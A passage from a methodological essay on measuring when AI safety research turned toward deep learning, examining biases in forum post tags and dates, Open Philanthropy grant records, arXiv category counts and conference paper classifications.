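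How carefully moderators tag posts can also vary. In *Follow and filter topics*, the EA Forum's team admitted that it had not been applying the "Community" topic very carefully and promised to apply it more regularly. An apparent rise in that topic afterwards could result from better tagging.

### Dates that are wrong and posts that are missing

A post's date can differ from the day it appeared on the forum. The earliest post in the 2026 crawl is dated 1 January 2005, but LessWrong opened in March 2009. Yudkowsky started it with essays from Overcoming Bias, a blog that began only in November 2006, according to the EA Forum's wiki. The EA Forum has a post dated 1972. Such dates can make a forum seem to have discussed a subject before it opened.

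The original dates of imported essays are still the right ones for some questions. An essay from 2007 is evidence of what its author thought in 2007, wherever it appeared. But a series meant to show when a forum's members took up a subject should start when the forum opened and leave out imported essays. The same applies to the posts that the Alignment Forum took over from its predecessor.

Cross-posts can cause the opposite error. When someone copies an essay from a personal blog to LessWrong and the site records the day of copying, the idea looks newer than it is. The tagging campaign may have added a few of these. In the open-call thread, a reader wanted to tag essays from other blogs, and someone suggested creating link posts for them. An essay from 2010 with a link post from 2020 would count towards 2020. Link posts make up 12% of the crawl, so a sensible check is to calculate the onset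 date with and without them.

Deleted posts are harder to correct for because they leave nothing to count. Old posts have had longer to disappear, so a count will tend to exaggerate growth. A subject's share of posts is distorted only if authors delete posts on some subjects more than others, for instance because they are embarrassed by old predictions about AI. Earlier downloads offer a partial check. Kirchner and colleagues shared the dataset of about 28,000 LessWrong posts they collected for their 2022 study, so an analyst could look for posts in it that are missing from the 2026 crawl.

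### Prolific authors

A few people write a large share of the posts on both forums. The five most prolific authors in the 2026 crawl wrote 4,401 posts, almost 10% of the total, and Yudkowsky alone wrote 1,048. The concentration can be much greater within a single subject. Kirchner and colleagues found a group of 988 forum posts and papers on the theoretical foundations of alignment, of which Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154. The five most frequent authors in that group had 444 credits between them, so they wrote at most 45% of the items, and less if they co-wrote any with each other.

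One person's change of interest can look like a change in the field. Suppose 20 people each write one post a month, and two of those posts concern neural networks. The next month, a newcomer also publishes ten posts on neural networks. The topic's share of posts rises from 10% to 40%, but its share of authors rises only from 10% (two of 20) to 14% (three of 21). If the newcomer then stops writing, the share of posts falls back to 10%.

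Counting distinct authors protects against this, but the author data have gaps. About 3% of posts in the crawl have no author, partly because some older imported posts lost that information. The Alignment Forum didn't let all its users list more than one author until 2019, so earlier joint work can look like the work of one person. An analyst should also check whether the authors behind a rise are new. A field can turn to deep learning because its existing researchers change their minds or because people who already work on deep learning join, and an analyst can't tell which from the total number of authors.

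*From Paperclips to Bombs* found that most authors in its data wrote about both hypothetical and practical dangers, and concluded from this that the community as a whole had changed its emphasis rather than split into two camps.

### Posts, words, comments and votes

Other measures can give different answers from the number of posts. A third analysis of the EA Forum ranked topics for 2023 in three ways, with these results for the top three:

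| Topic | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by total karma of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Building effective altruism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Community | 3 | 1 | 2 |

AI safety had the most posts of any subject that year, but arguments about the effective altruism movement, which was going through several scandals, drew more comments. The analyst who grouped topics into broad categories found that posts criticising effective altruism got the most comments and the highest scores on average, and thought that technical posts got fewer comments because most readers didn't know enough to reply. Comment counts may therefore understate interest in a technical subject such as deep learning, especially early on, when few readers understand it.

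The measures can also peak at different times. On the EA Forum, the numbers of posts and words peaked in August 2022, when a widely promoted book about the long-term future came out. Comments and votes peaked that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a source of funding for the movement, collapsed.

Word counts give more weight to long, careful work, but a few very long posts can dominate them. The median length of a LessWrong post in the crawl is 577 words, and the mean is 1,324. Comment counts are even more uneven, with a median of four per post and a maximum of 2,001. A single long thread that mentions neural networks in passing could have more comments than hundreds of ordinary posts combined.

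Votes are the least useful measure for dating a shift. Each vote counts for more now than it used to, and the crawl records only each post's total in May 2026, so some of the votes on a post from 2013 may come from people who read it ten years later. Votes also depend on which posts the site shows. In January 2023 LessWrong began ranking posts on rationality and world modelling as if they had ten extra points, for anyone who had not changed the default settings. This probably brought those posts more readers, and so more votes, without any change in what people were writing.

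The number of distinct authors per month is probably the best single measure of the turn to deep learning, and it helps to report the number of posts alongside it. If the number of posts rises but the number of authors doesn't, a few enthusiasts are responsible for the increase. Comments are worth searching separately because people can mention a new result there the day it comes out, long before anyone writes a post about it.

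### The missing count of "deep learning"

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often LessWrong posts mentioned "deep learning" or "neural network" before 2018. Such a count would be one of the most direct indicators of the field's shift toward deep learning, and it would not depend on tags. The 2026 crawl contains the full text needed to produce it.

The query would select posts dated from March 2009 to December 2017, excluding event announcements, which are mostly about meetups. It would remove formatting and quoted passages, then search for "deep learning" and for "neural net", which also finds "neural nets" and "neural networks". It should report the two terms separately, because neural networks are much older than deep learning and also come up in discussions of the brain. For each month, it would give the number of posts with at least one match, the number with at least three,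 and the number of distinct authors, each next to the total for all posts. A second run would do the same for comments.

Dividing the number of posts about neural networks by all LessWrong posts would measure how much the whole forum talked about neural networks, and most of the forum was not about AI. To measure a change within AI safety, the analyst should divide by posts about AI. The AI tag could identify these, but people applied it to old posts years later, so a keyword list that includes older terms such as "Friendly AI" would be a useful alternative. If the tag and the keyword list give very different dates for the shift, much of the result depends on how the analyst defines an AI post.

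Someone would still have to read a sample of the matches from each year, because a post can criticize the topic it mentions. A commenter on Raemon's post argued that Yudkowsky's early essays, which the forum's culture is based on, were dismissive of neural networks. An early post that repeated this view would match the search even if its author did not intend to work on neural networks.

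## Reading Open Philanthropy's grant records

A grant's date and amount come from the organisation that made it, whereas people often tag forum posts years after they were written. Grant records are still difficult to use, because Open Philanthropy sometimes revised amounts after the award, combined separate grants in one entry, and published only one of the several dates that could help date a shift in research focus.

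### What an entry contains

The database's downloadable file, which DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* reproduces, has five columns: the grant's title, the organisation, the focus area, the amount and the date. The focus area is the programme that Open Philanthropy filed the grant under. AI safety grants were usually filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which covers much more than technical research. It includes grants for work on computational complexity theory, export controls for AI chips, policy advocacy and training camps, so an analyst interested in research topics has to reclassify the grants.

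The focus area label can also be wrong. In 2022, an analyst counted 107 AI grants on the website but found only three with that label in the downloaded file. Anyone who filtered only the file would have concluded that Open Philanthropy had barely funded AI.

One entry can contain several grants. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, keeps a nearly identical database, which at one point listed $523,800 for the Australian advocacy group Good Ancestors, dated December 2024. Open Philanthropy's entry for the same work describes two grants totalling $580,236. Open Philanthropy apparently added the second grant to the first one's entry, so an analyst counting entries would record one grant and give all the money the same date.

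The same problem affects a much larger entry, for a call for proposals on deep learning. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* set a deadline of January 2022 and offered each project up to $1 million over up to two years. A single entry dated April 2022, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, covers all the recipients. Open Philanthropy originally gave the total as $14,459,002 and later raised it to $15,700,072. Good Ventures' entry of the same title gives $16,604,737 and names an interpretability researcher who is missing from Open Philanthropy's revised version, so some of the extra money probably went to people who joined the list later. All three versions are dated April 2022.

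### From first conversation to finished work

A grant usually begins with a conversation between a grantmaker and a possible recipient. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigation then takes one to three months, or four to six for complex grants. Senior staff usually decide within another week or two. After that, a partner organisation does the legal checks, formally approves the grant and pays it. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and US non-profits, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

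Here is how the dates might fall for an invented two-year grant to a US university:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First conversation | September 2023 |
| Formal approval | Mid-December 2023 |
| Payment | Early February 2024 |
| Entry appears on the website | May 2024 |
| Work paid for | February 2024 to February 2026 |

Both databases give the month and year of an "award date", which could mean when the grant was approved or when it was paid, so this grant might count towards either 2023 or 2024. This uncertainty is serious for a monthly series, but for a yearly one it matters mainly when many approvals come in December.

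The award date is a reasonable estimate of when the funder decided, since more than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve go on to receive money. It is less useful for dating the researcher's change of interest, which must have come before the first conversation or the application. The database contains neither of those dates, although the deadline of a call for proposals is a rough substitute. To measure how much research was going on, it is better to spread each grant over the years it pays for.

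The publication date determines which grants an analyst can see. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells recipients that a grant becomes public after payment. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* adds that publication was sometimes delayed because of a backlog or because recipients wanted to announce the grant first.

Open Philanthropy may have published some grants more than a year after awarding them. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ay-QHBK0mk* dates a $1,866,559 grant to the Center for AI Safety to October 2023, but in an Open Philanthropy listing the grant appears beside others from around January 2025. This inference assumes that the listing is in order of publication.

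### What changed when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) announced that its programmes were becoming funds that other donors could join, each with its own set of grants in place of one central database. The old field-building programme's work is now split between two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The new labels also apply to old grants. For example, Longterm Wiki lists the Center for AI Safety's 2023 grant under Navigating Transformative AI, a fund that did not exist at the time. An analyst who combines old and new downloads therefore has to match the labels and remove duplicates, or the reorganised records will look like a shift in priorities.

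Recent grants are also harder to classify. Coefficient Giving stopped writing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025, so the title is now the main clue to what a newer grant is for. Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients in 2023 and also removed some names from older pages, so it is difficult to tell whether two grants went to the same person.

The records also omit a growing share of the money. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" because it generally left out donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If the new fund databases include them, totals will rise for that reason alone.

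### The apparent fall in technical funding

In October 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours going through the database and published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Barnes took the grants under the AI-risk label, excluded those on policy, and sorted the rest by research area, mostly from their titles. Technical grants came to $28 million so far that year, and 68% of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Excluding these, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

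Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that some approved grants were not yet online. According to the replies, much of the money for building up the field was under a different programme label.

The first objection affects the projection. If 68% of $28 million went to evaluations, about $9 million went to everything else. The projected $10.8 million is 1.2 times that, which is what scaling ten months up to twelve would give. That scaling allows for grants Open Philanthropy had not yet made, but not for grants it had made and not yet published.

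The error can be large even if spending is steady. Suppose a funder awards $5 million a month and publishes each grant three months later. At the end of October, its database shows seven months of that year's awards, or $35 million. An analyst who treats this as ten months of spending will project $42 million for the year instead of $60 million, and wrongly report a 30% fall.

Berger later gave round figures for the whole of 2024, which allow a rough check:

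| | Barnes, October 2024 | From Berger's figures, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants in 2024 | $28 million so far | About $50 million |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 68% | About half |
| Other technical grants | $10.8 million, projected | About $25 million |
| Fall in other technical grants since 2022 | 83% | About 60% |

Scaling Barnes's $28 million up to twelve months gives about $34 million, still a third short of Berger's total. Late publication could explain much of the gap, although Open Philanthropy may also have made more grants than usual at the end of the year. The 60% is approximate because it compares Barnes's figure for 2022 with Berger's for 2024, and the two may define technical work differently. Berger's $25 million for benchmarks covers only those for agents built on large language models. The fall was steeper if Open Philanthropy also paid for other evaluations,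 since that left less for everything else, and smaller if Barnes counted training programmes as technical and Berger did not.

The second objection is also right. A search for the AI-risk label misses grants to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, and ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment work, because those grants are listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at a combined $168 million, more than three times Berger's figure for technical research.

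Barnes was right that evaluations received an unusually large share of technical funding in 2024, about half even by Berger's figures. Other technical funding probably fell, but by much less than 83%. The records don't show that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in technical safety. Berger thought the organisation had spent too slowly, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, moved to other work in 2024, and a search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed. Grants can therefore fall because the funder has a vacancy, even if researchers are as interested as before.

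Even the 2022 peak depends on how an analyst counts multi-year grants. If the $16.6 million for deep-learning projects is spread evenly over two years from April 2022, about $6.2 million falls in 2022, $8.3 million in 2023 and $2.1 million in 2024. If Barnes counted the full amount in 2022, spreading it this way would bring 2022 and 2023 to about $52 million each, and the peak would disappear. A fair series would treat every multi-year grant the same way, including older ones still running in 2022, so the true trend could differ from both versions.

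### Dollars, grants and recipients

A few entries usually account for most of the dollars. One copy of the database has 47 entries for 2022 under the AI-risk label, totaling $72.3 million. The three largest, which make up 53% of the money, are the deep-learning call, a $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends, and a $10.7 million grant to the safety laboratory Redwood Research. The mean entry is about $1.5 million and the median about $309,000.

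Counting grants gives each one the same weight, which prevents a single large award from dominating the series. But the count then depends on how a funder divides its money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to who pays for AI safety work, gives these figures for 2025, some of them estimates:

| Funder | Dollars | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
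| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Manifund, a platform for small, fast grants, made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving with less than a sixtieth of the money. Adding Manifund's grants to a series that covered only Coefficient Giving would roughly double the number of grants but barely change the total dollar amount.

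Counting recipients comes closest to measuring how many people or groups have taken up a topic, but the organisation column doesn't reliably identify them. The deep-learning entry covers many laboratories in one line, but MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, is spread across several. In 2022 it received about $5.1 million through four entries under three organisation names, none of them its own.

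The number of distinct recipients is the best of these measures for dating a shift, provided the analyst splits grouped entries and merges entries for the same project. Dollar amounts are still worth reporting because they show whether the funder was experimenting or had made the topic a priority. Recalculating the onset date without the largest grant also helps, because if the date moves, it depends on one decision.

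### What a trend line can show

The 2022 analysis of 107 grants also fitted straight lines to the inflation-adjusted data. The first, of grant size against date, had an $R^2$ of 0.4%, meaning that date accounted for 0.4% of the variation in grant size. Grants shrank by an estimated $257,000 a year, but the standard error was $417,000, so the data were also compatible with growth.

The second line used annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and appeared to fit much better, with an $R^2$ of 42%. Adding the grants up by year had removed most of the visible scatter without adding any information. Totals grew by an estimated $9.3 million a year, with a standard error of $4.9 million. With only seven totals, these figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

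In the comments, a reader suggested that the grant sizes were too skewed for the method. The analyst tested this and rejected a normal distribution, but found that a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve, could fit well. Fitting the line to the logarithms would therefore have kept a few huge grants from dominating it. A straight line still couldn't show when a shift began, because it assumes the same change every year.

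### How one decision can look like a shift

Much of the 2024 funding for evaluations came from a single call for benchmarks of what language-model agents can do. According to Coefficient Giving's page for the call, the funder held a webinar for applicants in November 2023 and closed the call in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. The call excluded projects that measured a model's values or its resistance to harmful requests, so applicants had to propose tests of capability. The funder had chosen to support evaluations by November 2023, though a chart of grants by award date would show the shift in 2024.

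The awards also continued after the call closed. One of them, recorded in Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*, dates from April 2025 and funds two years of work. One decision about priorities therefore affects award totals in at least two calendar years and affects research until 2027.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced that about $40 million would go to technical work over five months, close to what the organisation had committed in all of 2024. Anyone looking for a sudden change in technical funding in 2025 would probably find one, at a time the funder had chosen in advance.

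By 2026 individual grants were large enough to have the same effect. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million that year for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Spending did jump, but that isn't evidence that hundreds of researchers changed topic in August.

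Coefficient Giving had meanwhile sped up its approvals. It approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions can temporarily raise the number of awards even if demand hasn't grown. If ten good proposals arrive every month and the wait falls from four months to one, the funder makes about 40 awards in the month of the change and ten a month after that.

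### Whether grants come before the research

A call for proposals sometimes funds work that people have already begun. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records an August 2024 award of $1,052,500 from the benchmarks call. The group had already received support in September 2023, two months before the webinar, and its interest in the field may well be older than either grant.

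Other grants are more likely to start new work. The 2025 call invited people who had "barely thought about" its topics, and Resolution was a new organisation when it received its $160 million. Renewals are the weakest evidence of a new interest, because their timing generally depends on when the previous grant runs out.

In older entries, first grants are fairly easy to tell from renewals because the summaries usually mention earlier support. The analyst could then check whether each first-time recipient had published on the topic before the award. Comparing total awards with total papers, as Börner and colleagues did for the National Science Foundation, can show which rose first but not whether a particular grant started a particular project.

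### Money outside the database

Open Philanthropy left out some grants because publishing them could endanger recipients, help their political opponents or invade their privacy. These omissions probably affect policy work more than technical research. If so, the technical share of grants is lower than the published records suggest, but the estimated date of a shift in focus is distorted only if the rate of omission changes.

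Open Philanthropy's grant records don't show the final topic when a grantee regrants the money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report says that Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. The fund then made its own grants, many of them to individuals. Open Philanthropy's database doesn't show what those people worked on, and adding the fund's records to it counts some of the money twice.

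Other funders are also becoming more important. In the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 but only a little over half of what funders expect to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. A topic could therefore decline in Coefficient Giving's records because another donor had taken over funding it.

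Open Philanthropy's grant records don't include AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. If a researcher leaves a grant-funded non-profit to do the same work at an AI company, the records show a loss even though the amount of research is unchanged. The distortion is probably worst for experiments on large neural networks, since the companies that build them have the computing power and access to models. Grant records may therefore understate the field's turn to deep learning. They also cannot show whether that turn began in the first three years after AlexNet, because Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants only in 2015.

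## Counting papers on arXiv and at conferences

arXiv opened in 1991, long before AlexNet, so its papers can show what researchers were working on in the years before Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grants. Anyone can download its records, which give each paper's title, authors, abstract, categories and dates. Counting the papers on a topic is still difficult, because the categories match research topics poorly and because computer scientists now post a much larger share of their work on arXiv than they once did.

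### How arXiv sorts papers

Every arXiv paper has one primary category, such as cs.AI for artificial intelligence or cs.LG for machine learning. Authors can also cross-list a paper in other categories. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears, though they don't peer-review it. They can decline it, move it to a different category, and add or remove cross-listings. They can also reclassify papers that are already public, so a paper's category, like a forum post's tag, may have changed since it was posted.

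The category names can mislead. According to arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, cs.AI covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multi-agent systems and language. What remains includes expert systems, theorem proving and planning. Most deep learning papers therefore belong in cs.LG for machine learning, cs.CV for vision, cs.CL for language, or cs.NE, which covers neural networks along with genetic algorithms and artificial life. An analyst who searched only cs.AI for a shift to deep learning would find mainly cross-listed papers.

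The machine learning category, cs.LG, is too broad for counting AI safety papers. It covers all machine learning research, and arXiv also recommends it for papers that apply machine learning to other subjects, so it can include both a paper on forecasting crop yields and one on making neural networks safe. AI safety papers are also spread across many categories. Interpretability fits in cs.LG, regulation in cs.CY (computers and society), attacks on chatbots in cs.CR (security), and agent foundations in cs.AI or one of the categories for logic and game theory.

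Adding up the totals for several arXiv categories counts cross-listed papers more than once. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting a paper once if it is listed in any of arXiv's 40 computer science categories. To compare categories, it divides each paper equally among its categories. By this method, eight AI-related categories account for 70.5% of the growth in arXiv's computer science papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025.

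A topic's share of an arXiv category can also fall while the number of papers on it grows, if the category grows faster. The technology writer 闻乐 (2026), citing arXiv's figures, reports that submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled. If the number of cs.AI papers on some topic had also doubled, the topic's share of cs.AI would have fallen by about two-thirds.

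### arXiv's growing coverage

Sutton and Gong (2017) measured what share of computer science papers are posted on arXiv. For each of 82,427 papers from 63 selective conferences between 2007 and 2017, they looked for an arXiv paper with exactly the same title and at least part of an author's name in common. They found a match for under 1% of the papers from 2007 and 23% of those from 2017. In machine learning and theoretical computer science the figure for 2017 was over 60%, while some other areas hardly used arXiv. The matching rule was strict, but they estimated that it found 94% of true matches.

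Growth in the use of arXiv can look like a shift in research focus. Suppose researchers write 100 papers on neural networks every year, and post 10% of them to arXiv in 2012 and 60% in 2017. The arXiv count rises from 10 to 60, although the amount of research hasn't changed.

Using shares doesn't solve the problem, because some areas adopted arXiv faster than others. Suppose the rest of computer science produces 900 papers a year, and its authors post 5% of them in 2012 and 15% in 2017. Neural networks then rise from 18% of the papers on arXiv (10 of 55) to 31% (60 of 195). Sutton and Gong found sharp increases in arXiv use from 2014 in both vision and language research, so this distortion overlaps with the years when AI safety researchers may have been responding to AlexNet. An analyst can roughly correct for it by dividing each area's count by its posting rate for that year, or count papers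 at a fixed set of conferences instead.

Later figures also suggest that arXiv has grown much faster than research has. Li and colleagues found that computer science papers on arXiv increased by about 21% a year (19 log points) from 2010–2012 to 2023–2025. Formal publications in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, increased by only about 5% a year over a slightly shorter period. Some of the gap must come from preprints that never reach a journal or conference. But many of arXiv's new authors were already doing research, since about three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had previously published elsewhere.

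Changes in arXiv's rules can also make paper counts hard to compare over time. In October 2025, arXiv announced that computer science reviews and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review elsewhere before it will consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). AI safety has many papers of this kind, so a fall in their number after that date might not reflect a change in researchers' interests. In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for newcomers to post without a personal endorsement, which probably affects independent researchers more than academics.

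A third change followed on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools were helping people write papers faster. Monthly submissions had doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 two years later. They still rose to 42,000 in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

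### Sorting papers and posts into five groups

Kirchner and colleagues grouped documents by their text rather than by arXiv's categories. Their 2022 analysis covered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment. They combined each paper's title and abstract, and used the opening paragraphs of posts that had no abstract. A language model built for scientific papers then turned each text into an embedding of 768 numbers.

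Kirchner and colleagues sorted the embeddings with k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centre points, here five, and assigns every document to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its documents and reassigns the documents, repeating these two steps until the groups settle. To name the groups, they looked at who had written most in each, and they checked the names against the most frequent words.

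| Group | Documents | Subject | Mostly found on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual theory | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and stopping AI from acting against them | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | arXiv |
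| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Alignment Forum |

The group sizes are best treated as approximate, because they add up to 3,201 although the two sources contained only 2,845 documents. The number of groups also depended partly on judgement. Documents from the same period tended to have similar embeddings, so a group may grow or shrink partly because vocabulary has changed.

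Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so an analyst who counts only forum posts will tend to find a weaker shift toward deep learning than one who counts only papers. If the analyst combines the two, the result also depends on how many documents come from each source. Suppose 80% of papers and 20% of posts concern neural networks every year. With 100 of each, the combined share is 50%. If the next year's data contain 200 posts but only 50 papers, the combined share falls to 32%. This would look like a move away from neural networks, even though the share within each source stayed the same.

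### Repairing a false decline

A gap of this kind in Kirchner and colleagues' data produced the false decline in arXiv papers after 2019. They had extended their 2020 bibliography with two other reading lists, a newsletter and papers they found themselves. A list made in 2020 contains no later papers, and it probably misses some recent ones that its compilers hadn't yet seen.

To find the missing papers, they built a classifier:

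1. They used the 707 papers already in the collection as examples of alignment research.
2. For contrast, they collected 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that were not in the collection themselves.
3. They trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of 80% of these papers. This method gives each of the 768 numbers a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0% to 100%.
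4. They tested the classifier on the remaining 20%.
5. They downloaded every paper in cs.AI, where most of the known alignment papers were, and scored each one.
6. They added the papers that scored above 75%, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores of forum posts and at individual papers.

In the test, the area under the curve was 0.75. Given one alignment paper and one contrasting paper picked at random, the alignment paper has a 75% chance of getting the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance, but a classifier at this level can still make many mistakes. The test was hard, since papers that alignment researchers cite are often on similar subjects, and some may have been alignment papers missing from the bibliography. The classifier reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, a much easier task.

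The decline vanished once the classifier had added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number.

Kirchner and colleagues were very probably right that the decline came from missing data. Their repaired curve is weaker evidence of how fast alignment research grew, because the number of false matches would also have risen as cs.AI expanded. If a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated papers, it adds 100 false matches in a year with 2,000 unrelated papers and 500 in a year with 10,000. The search also missed any alignment paper listed in cs.LG or cs.CY but not cs.AI.

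Even a perfect classifier might not have given a precise date for the first response to AlexNet. Kirchner and colleagues describe growth from fewer than 20 documents a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. When a field produces fewer than 20 documents a year, two or three prolific researchers could change its apparent direction.

### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept, so analysts don't have to rely on a bibliography. A 2026 tracker used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Silva and Oduro used the same general approach for their ten conferences.

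| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | 0.7% over both years |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | (see 2021) | (see 2021) |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
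| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | – |

The tracker's count for 2026 doesn't include NeurIPS, but it was already higher than the count for the whole of 2025. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so the 2026 share is reasonably comparable with earlier years.

Both series show safety's share more than doubling between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than if the projects were independent, because they share much of their data and method. The tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, and both projects have the same number of papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both also use DeepSeek language models to sort papers into nearly identical classes, and both define safety around advanced AI and misalignment. If this definition or these models caused papers from certain years to be misclassified, both series would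 probably contain the same error.

The seven other conferences in Silva and Oduro's data provide a partial check. If Silva and Oduro found as many safety papers as the tracker did at the three conferences both projects cover, then the other seven had 59 safety papers out of 4,117 in 2023 (1.4%) and 210 out of 5,609 in 2024 (3.7%). The share of safety papers therefore seems to have risen at language, ethics and general AI conferences too.

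The size of the jump also helps explain the similar timing. When a share nearly triples in a year, including or excluding some borderline papers usually changes the share but not the year of its largest rise. That year is more likely to change under a definition that adds a large, older body of research, such as work on the robustness of image classifiers.

These series show machine learning researchers taking up safety, which is a different shift from the one that followed AlexNet. They begin in 2019 or later, when deep learning already dominated these conferences. The closest they come to showing safety researchers moving away from older theory is in agent foundations, which fell from 17.6% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But those percentages correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the share fell because the number of other safety papers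 grew.

### From finished work to published paper

The best date to use for an arXiv paper is usually the day the author submitted the first version, because later versions can appear years afterwards. The paper's identifier also contains a year and month, but *Availability of submissions* explains that these show when arXiv announced the paper. An analysis of 63,847 papers from 2015 to 2026 found that the median wait between submission and announcement was one working day in cs.AI and cs.LG. In cs.CY, where many papers on AI policy belong, it was two days, but a tenth of papers waited 21 days or more. A monthly series based on identifiers would place some policy papers a month late.

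Conferences add a much longer delay. ICLR's deadline falls in the year before the conference, so papers in its 2024 proceedings describe work mostly finished in 2023. Each rejection can add several months. Suppose a group finishes a paper and posts it on arXiv in September 2022. One conference rejects it in January 2023, another in May, and a third accepts it in September for a meeting in December. The paper counts towards 2022 in the arXiv data and, 15 months later, towards 2023 in the conference data. The experiments might have begun in 2021.

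arXiv shows new work earlier only if authors post before a conference accepts their paper. Wang et al. (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, found arXiv versions of 1,158 papers submitted to ICLR for the years 2017 to 2020. Authors had posted 948 of these, or 82%, before they learned whether ICLR would accept them.

The habit of posting papers on arXiv before acceptance varies a lot between fields. Of the accepted 2017 papers that Sutton and Gong found on arXiv, 73% of those from ICML were posted before the acceptance decision, but only 20% of those from ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing. ACL required authors to declare any preprint and rejected their papers without review if they didn't. Two fields could therefore take up a topic at the same time but appear on arXiv to have done so months apart.

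As with grants, late publication makes counts for the most recent years look too low. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) studied which of 141,961 computer science preprints had later appeared in journals or at conferences. The data came from July 2019, but the sample stopped at 2017 because publication can take a long time. Li and colleagues likewise ended their DBLP comparison at 2023, since DBLP was still adding recent publications.

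### Topics that hardly reach conferences

Some parts of AI safety are almost absent from conference papers. Among the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, but only nine are about control, meaning methods for preventing harm even from an AI system that is working against its operators. Five are about "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Two are about AI welfare, and three are about biological risks. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers in total on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks.

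Much of this research appears in company reports, preprints, workshop papers and forum posts. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. If the recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for benchmarks published in one of those tracks, the conference data would omit their papers and understate the effect of the grants.

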